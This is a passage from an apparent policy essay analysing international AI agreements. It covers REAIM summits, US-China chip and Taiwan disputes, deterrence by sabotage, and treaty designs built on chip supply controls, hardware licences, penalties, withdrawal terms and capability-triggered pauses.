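Other governments have tried to develop broader rules through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the resulting texts is binding, and no body judges whether a state has followed them.

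| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Commitment to 20 principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the latest text, Reuters reported in February 2026. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, testing and training. States would share information about their oversight where national security allowed. Russia has stayed out of the whole process. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead.

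If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, the United States and China privately accepted the central principle of a text that both had declined to endorse nine months earlier. Perhaps they find it easier to reassure each other than to accept 20 principles in front of 83 other countries. The REAIM texts may still help signatories' armed forces train and buy weapons in compatible ways, but they can do little to prevent war between powers that have not signed.

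### Chips and Taiwan

Misunderstanding would play a smaller part in a conflict over chips or Taiwan. The American export controls and China's claim to Taiwan are both public. Xinhua reports that at Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. The two governments disagreed mainly about what each might do later. China cannot easily convince the United States that it would never cut off Taiwan's chip exports if it controlled the island, and the United States would have trouble assuring China that it would relax its chip controls for good in return for restraint.

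The chip controls make Taiwan's factories less valuable to China, because it cannot buy their best products. But they also reduce what China would lose if a blockade stopped production, while American AI companies would lose their main source of chips. A blockade might therefore appeal to a Chinese government that believed it was about to lose the AI race, although the economic and military risks would still be enormous.

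Threats over supplies also go in both directions. In June 2026, Bessent warned of retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Months later, China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* cites the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero's view that China needs good relations with Trump to stop a spiral of export controls. Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as both were in charge, but even if that is true, Trump has only about two years left in office.

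Existing AI bodies have no mandate to settle the status of Taiwan, and their censure of a blockade would give governments no new information, as was the case with censure of Japan's conquest of Manchuria. These bodies could be more useful by keeping talks on AI safety separate from such disputes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts that are not part of any bargain, with export controls discussed elsewhere. The experts could then keep meeting during a trade dispute, if both countries' leaders allowed it.

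### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Fearon's commitment problem is most severe when a state thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent has said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A Chinese leader who felt the same way about an American victory would have a reason to act before it happened.

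*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that this danger could keep the peace. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would not make a bid for dominance because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can already do this because data centres are large and vulnerable. To make deterrence safer, they suggest building data centres away from cities, making clear how a dispute would escalate, and using inspections to show which projects are harmless.

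In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr dispute the nuclear comparison and warn that the policy could be destabilising. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has plainly happened, whereas a state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, based on a guess about how close it was. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see enough of each other's projects or be confident that sabotage would stop them. A developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere, and repairing a damaged data centre may take only months. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could also start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

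Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied that deterrence is still the best available option and that governments can make its thresholds clearer over time. I think the critics have the better case on reliability, but the danger is still real because a government could still be tempted to carry out a threat that is too uncertain to deter a developer.

### Whether a compact would steady or provoke such threats

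A simple calculation shows how a compact could do either. Suppose that a rival's dominance would cost a state 100, that sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of preventing it, and that retaliation and blame would cost the saboteur 20. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the state thinks the chance that the project will lead to dominance is above

20 ÷ (0.7 × 100) = 29 per cent

If inspections convinced the state that this chance was 10 per cent rather than 40, it would hold back. An agreed limit on training would also make the threat clearer, because each side would know which projects the other would not tolerate. But a government that expected sabotage even if it kept within the limit would have little reason to comply, so the threat would not deter it.

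Inspections could also make an attack easier. If a saboteur learned from them where to strike and its chance of success rose to 90 per cent, the threshold would fall to 22 per cent. Coe and Vaynman identify this danger in arms control generally. A formal finding of breach could have a similar effect by making sabotage look justified, and the body could not control how its members responded. If the finding halved the harm a saboteur expected from retaliation and blame, the original threshold would fall to 14 per cent.

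Something like this may have happened to Iran. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack long before, so the finding probably did not cause it, but Iranian officials accused the agency of providing a pretext. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost track of its stock of highly enriched uranium.

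## Designs in which members do the enforcing

Iran's case shows the danger of announcing a breach and leaving each member to decide how to respond. Under several proposals, governments would agree on the consequences beforehand. The central body would do little more than judge and coordinate, while the members would withhold chips, impose sanctions or switch off computers. The table shows how three designs would handle a breach.

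| | Chip agreement | US–China coalition | Mutual halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach | An international AI agency | A council of the two powers, or one of them alone | Any state that holds a key |
| Who acts | States that supply chips | Members, together or singly | The same state |
| What the violator loses | New chips | Hardware and trade, and in the last resort its data centres | The use of chips it already has |
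| How it recovers | The agency finds it compliant again | The coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped | The key holder renews its permission |

### Chips for members in good standing

Belfield proposes two linked institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether states applied them, and help members benefit from the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the agency found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly makes exports of nuclear material depend on international safeguards.

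Suppose a member state lets a company train a large model without the required risk assessment. The agency discovers this from data centre records and finds the state non-compliant. Licensing offices in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea then refuse to approve new chip sales to that state. The state keeps its existing chips, but its developers fall behind as those chips age. Once the state has enforced the rule, the agency reports that it complies, and the supplier countries reconsider their refusals.

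Belfield also describes chip features that would allow milder or stronger penalties. Suppliers could sell a customer they don't fully trust chips that connect to one another slowly, making them hard to combine into a cluster for frontier training. Later chips could need a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slow down or stop without it. Belfield suggests this for smuggled chips, but suppliers could also use it against a state that broke the rules after delivery.

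The suppliers would lose sales every time they imposed the penalty. Belfield expects them to accept this because they would not want their own regulation undercut by a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. That is plausible for a small haven but less plausible for a customer as large as China, given how hard the Dutch government has fought to protect ASML's remaining sales there.

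China would probably not join anyway. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because the US and China are hostile to each other, China is angry about the export controls, and the West fears Chinese espionage. The agreement would also build on those controls, which Belfield says are mainly meant to limit the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build advanced chips. To join, China would have to let its rivals inspect its data centres in return for a supply of chips that they could cut off again. Belfield replies that the existing controls cut China off completely, while the agreement would at least offer a path to relaxing them. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, since China can buy H200 chips under licence without admitting AI inspectors.

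The agreement could also do little to punish the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield comes closest to addressing this problem when discussing a joint AI project between the United States and its allies. If the United States excluded the allies, they could start their own project with Dutch lithography, East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French or Scandinavian electricity. Belfield doubts that they would, because the East Asian governments depend on American protection against China. Those governments would be even less likely to risk losing that protection because an American company had broken a testing rule.

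Countries that buy many chips but regulate AI lightly, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent having to satisfy their suppliers. Belfield concedes that critics could call the agreement as unfair as the NPT, which lets only some states have nuclear weapons. The proposed remedy is the agency's second job, sharing AI's benefits, which is modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. More than 90 per cent of UN members belong to that agency, so an unequal system can attract most countries if it offers them something useful.

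### A coalition led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the two leading powers jointly in charge. Members would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared and monitored site. Normally, only members could buy AI chips. Both powers would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even to a member, because a state could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

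If the United States and China agree that a third state is training a forbidden model, their council can order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft treats protective actions as a last resort and requires a member that takes one to state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. The member must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, or once the accused state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the equipment.

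In a case against the United States, the American veto would block both the finding and any collective penalty, so China's only option would be to take protective action alone. Under the draft, members agree not to treat a proportionate protective action as aggression and not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine an American president honouring that clause after a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China could block any finding that it was disproportionate.

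The paper defends the vetoes by arguing that no AI agreement can work without both countries. It also argues that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. An explicit threat may be the better deterrent against a small state with one illegal data centre, but between nuclear powers it has the same weaknesses as deterrence by sabotage.

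One rule in the draft avoids the deadlock by requiring American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve in writing any training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it starts. Disagreement between the two powers, which lets the accused go unpunished in a dispute over a breach, here prevents the run from starting. The rule only works for runs that a state has declared, but it lets each power stop some of the other's work without sanctions or force.

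Smaller members would have little say. The two powers could amend the agreement alone, although other members could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. A government could therefore be bound by a limit it had never accepted, and it would lose its large chip clusters if it left. The council's members would at least pay the coalition's regular budget. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would probably not be a party. The proposal is for Taiwan to declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does under the NPT.

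### Whether everyone has to join

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in an essay that a coalition including the United States, China and their main suppliers could enforce an agreement without the rest of the world. The essay answers the common objection that a forbidden project could move to a country outside the agreement. Countries outside the coalition could not make state-of-the-art chips, because no other group of countries has the necessary factories and machines. They could not rent them either, because the coalition would monitor its own data centres. The chips they already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

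The coalition would also make membership attractive by offering supervised use of its computers, technical help for poorer countries, and a monitoring system that the founders had largely paid for. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services and lose access to chips and the raw materials for making them. The bans resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade limits because they would protect members' companies from competitors with lower costs.

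MIRI admits that partial membership cannot remove the danger entirely. Researchers might move to a country outside the coalition, and their discoveries could make a small stock of chips more useful. MIRI thinks that a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. The draft's own figures leave less room for comfort. They put the training time for 10^24 operations on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, at two years. If better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds every year, as the draft estimates they have done, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model after three years of such progress in

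730 days ÷ 27 = 27 days

Progress outside the coalition would probably be slower than the historical rate, which reflects the work of the whole industry. But the draft bans research among members because of such progress, and outsiders would not have accepted the ban. To stop them, the coalition would have to rely on pressure, arrests of researchers who travelled, and sabotage.

All of this assumes that China is a member. Without it, the coalition would face an outsider with its own chip industry, a large stock of foreign chips and nuclear weapons. MIRI's argument therefore applies to keeping a limit that the two leading powers already want, but gives neither of them a reason to want one.

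### Switching off each other's data centres

Cutting off new chips works slowly, and attacking a data centre may start a war. A third design would give each side control over chips the other already has. Every chip would need an operating licence, an electronic permission that expires unless other parties renew it. Scher and Thiergart list such licences among the chip features that engineers could develop.

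Suppose licences last 30 days and need approval from both the United States and China. If China concludes that an American company has broken the agreement, it stops approving American licences. The affected chips stop working within 30 days and start again when China is satisfied. China does not need a vote or a formal finding, and the United States cannot veto the penalty. The leading developer would be as exposed to penalties as everyone else, which is not true under either of the other designs.

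*An International Agreement* mentions licences of this kind and mutual "killswitches" as ways to make leaving harder, but does not require them. It also suggests that the powers could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. Its monitoring rules do permit a related chip feature that would let the council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. This would give the body itself an enforcement power, though either leading power could presumably use its veto to protect its own chips.

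Neither of two rival blocs would accept a lock that the other could secretly control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each bloc supply its own security processor for every device. The two processors would do the same calculations, and the device would lock if their results differed, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to defeat the system. Both blocs would still have to trust the sealed case around the processors, which might be possible if one bloc's case were placed inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc make the only security processor in its rival's chips, because that bloc could use a deliberate flaw in the licence system to restrict the chips.

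Inspectors would also check that factories built the devices correctly. If they took apart one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Random checks are therefore much better at preventing a large secret cluster than the theft of a model, which might need only one compromised device.

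Even a lock that worked perfectly could be abused. During a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, one government might stop renewing the other's licences although nobody had broken a rule on AI. The threat of retaliation would discourage this if both had equally much to lose. But a leader with 1,000 units of compute would lose ten times as much in a mutual shutdown as a follower with 100, so the United States, currently the leader, would have good reason to refuse such a system. Longer licences would give diplomats more time to settle a dispute, but also give a violator more time to finish its model. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights for chip owners. This might keep ordinary uses running, if the chips could reliably distinguish them from forbidden ones.

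The MIRI draft cites an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and it reports little progress towards them. It estimates that engineers could then add the controls to existing chips in one or two years, provided the chips had already been located. Until then, a member could agree to unplug a data centre in an emergency. Scher and Thiergart note that outsiders could confirm this from the site's power use, but that unplugging a whole site would also stop any other important computing there.

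### Penalties that keep states out

Harsh penalties make cheating less attractive, but they can also deter honest states from joining, because any system will sometimes punish the wrong one. An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose that a state gains 20 by cheating and has a 50 per cent chance of being penalised if it does. A state that joins and complies gains 10 overall, but has a chance b of suffering the same penalty by mistake. If the penalty costs F, complying is better than cheating when

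(0.5 − b) × F > 20

and joining is better than staying out when

b × F < 10

| Chance of a mistaken penalty (b) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 200 |
| 15% | 57 | 67 |
| 20% | 67 | 50 |

In the last row no penalty works, because one large enough to deter cheats would also keep honest states out of the compact. With better evidence, a smaller penalty can deter cheating, and honest states can accept a larger one.

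Belfield's agreement is also limited because suppliers can take away only what they provide. If a state values its supply of chips at 30, losing it cannot be a penalty of 44. China's efforts to use its own processors make the supply worth less to it every year. But for a small country that hosts foreign data centres, the supply may be worth far more than anything it could gain by breaking a rule.

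MIRI's bans and blacklists would penalize governments for staying out. They would increase membership, but some governments would join only because they had no good alternative. Interwar states that accepted arms limits under pressure were the most eager to escape them. Poorer states with no say over the rules might do the minimum and give inspectors little help, even if they never openly broke a commitment.

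### How long it lasts and how a member leaves

Finke looked at how eight earlier agreements end, including the nuclear treaties, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. They mostly have rules for how a single state can leave, and none sets conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. This gap matters more for AI than for biological weapons, which few people want to see return. A government that expects great benefits from AI will want to know when a limit would end before accepting it.

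Finke considers several possible conditions and finds a serious fault in each. A group of experts could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and refuse to accept the group's decision. A long period without accidents would prove little, because the AI systems in use would be weaker than those the agreement was holding back. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also deliberately cause an accident. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety.

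Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. The members would have to agree to these conditions, and if they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke bases this design on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they agreed on any cuts in the chemicals that deplete it. Finke would set the limit before the study because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer does.

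A fixed term has two drawbacks. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last year buying chips and preparing a huge training run. And if an extension needs everyone's consent, a member that wants to resume the race only has to reject every proposed condition and wait. The MIRI draft instead lasts indefinitely, so a member can keep the limit by refusing to change it.

The two proposals also treat departing members very differently, as a comparison with earlier treaties shows.

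| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, though many members dispute it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
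| MIRI draft, 2025 | Unlimited | 12 months | – |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 4 months | – |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Finke wants members to be free to respond before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but one frontier facility took only about four, so Finke chooses the shorter period. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten had a longer notice period.

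If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, a member of a treaty without one can normally leave only if the others consent or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members might qualify.

Four months' notice makes sense for a race against a newcomer, but it would give the United States and China little protection from each other because both already have large data centres. A site with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 operations in about a month, so a state that had prepared in secret could give notice and finish a very large model soon afterwards. Its rival would need to have made similar preparations, so the two states would be little better off than if they were racing.

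The MIRI draft would require a departing state to remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines during its 12 months' notice. The state would still be subject to protective actions after it left. MIRI found no earlier treaty that goes so far, and concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. The clause might also discourage states from joining, because a government that changed its mind would lose its most valuable computers even if it had broken no rule.

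### A pause when AI crosses a threshold

Governments that will not accept a limit now might agree on what to do if AI suddenly became much more powerful. Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched such a plan. A panel of experts would watch technical tests, investment and economic data for signs that AI was about to speed up technological progress dramatically. When the panel declared that AI had reached that point, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons and other urgent problems. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models.

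The September 2026 call led by Norway and Finland likewise suggests an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds, but it does not tie the meeting to a pause. Forethought's version includes a modest penalty, because a country that kept racing would lose its seat while others wrote the rules. The seat might not be worth much, since Forethought expects the United States to keep the final say to make the plan acceptable there.

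Nothing comparable would happen to the United States if it ignored the panel. Forethought's main answer is that the country could lose a month and keep most of its lead. If American models are seven months ahead, as Finke estimates, they would still be about six months ahead afterwards. Complying would also reduce the risk that frightened rivals would steal American models, cut off supplies or attack. Researchers could threaten to stop work if the government broke its promise, though this threat becomes weaker as AI systems take over more of the research.

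The treaties would be harder to enforce than the pause. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might soon be so powerful that nobody could make it comply, but replies that the country might keep its word anyway or agree to continue development through an international project. The convention would also meet too late if progress took off within days, and if the panel raised the alarm too early, governments would be less likely to pause the next time.

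Under the MIRI draft, an alarm could have a more immediate consequence. The head of its technical body could tighten training limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The new limits would last 30 days, and the United States and China would both have to approve keeping them longer.
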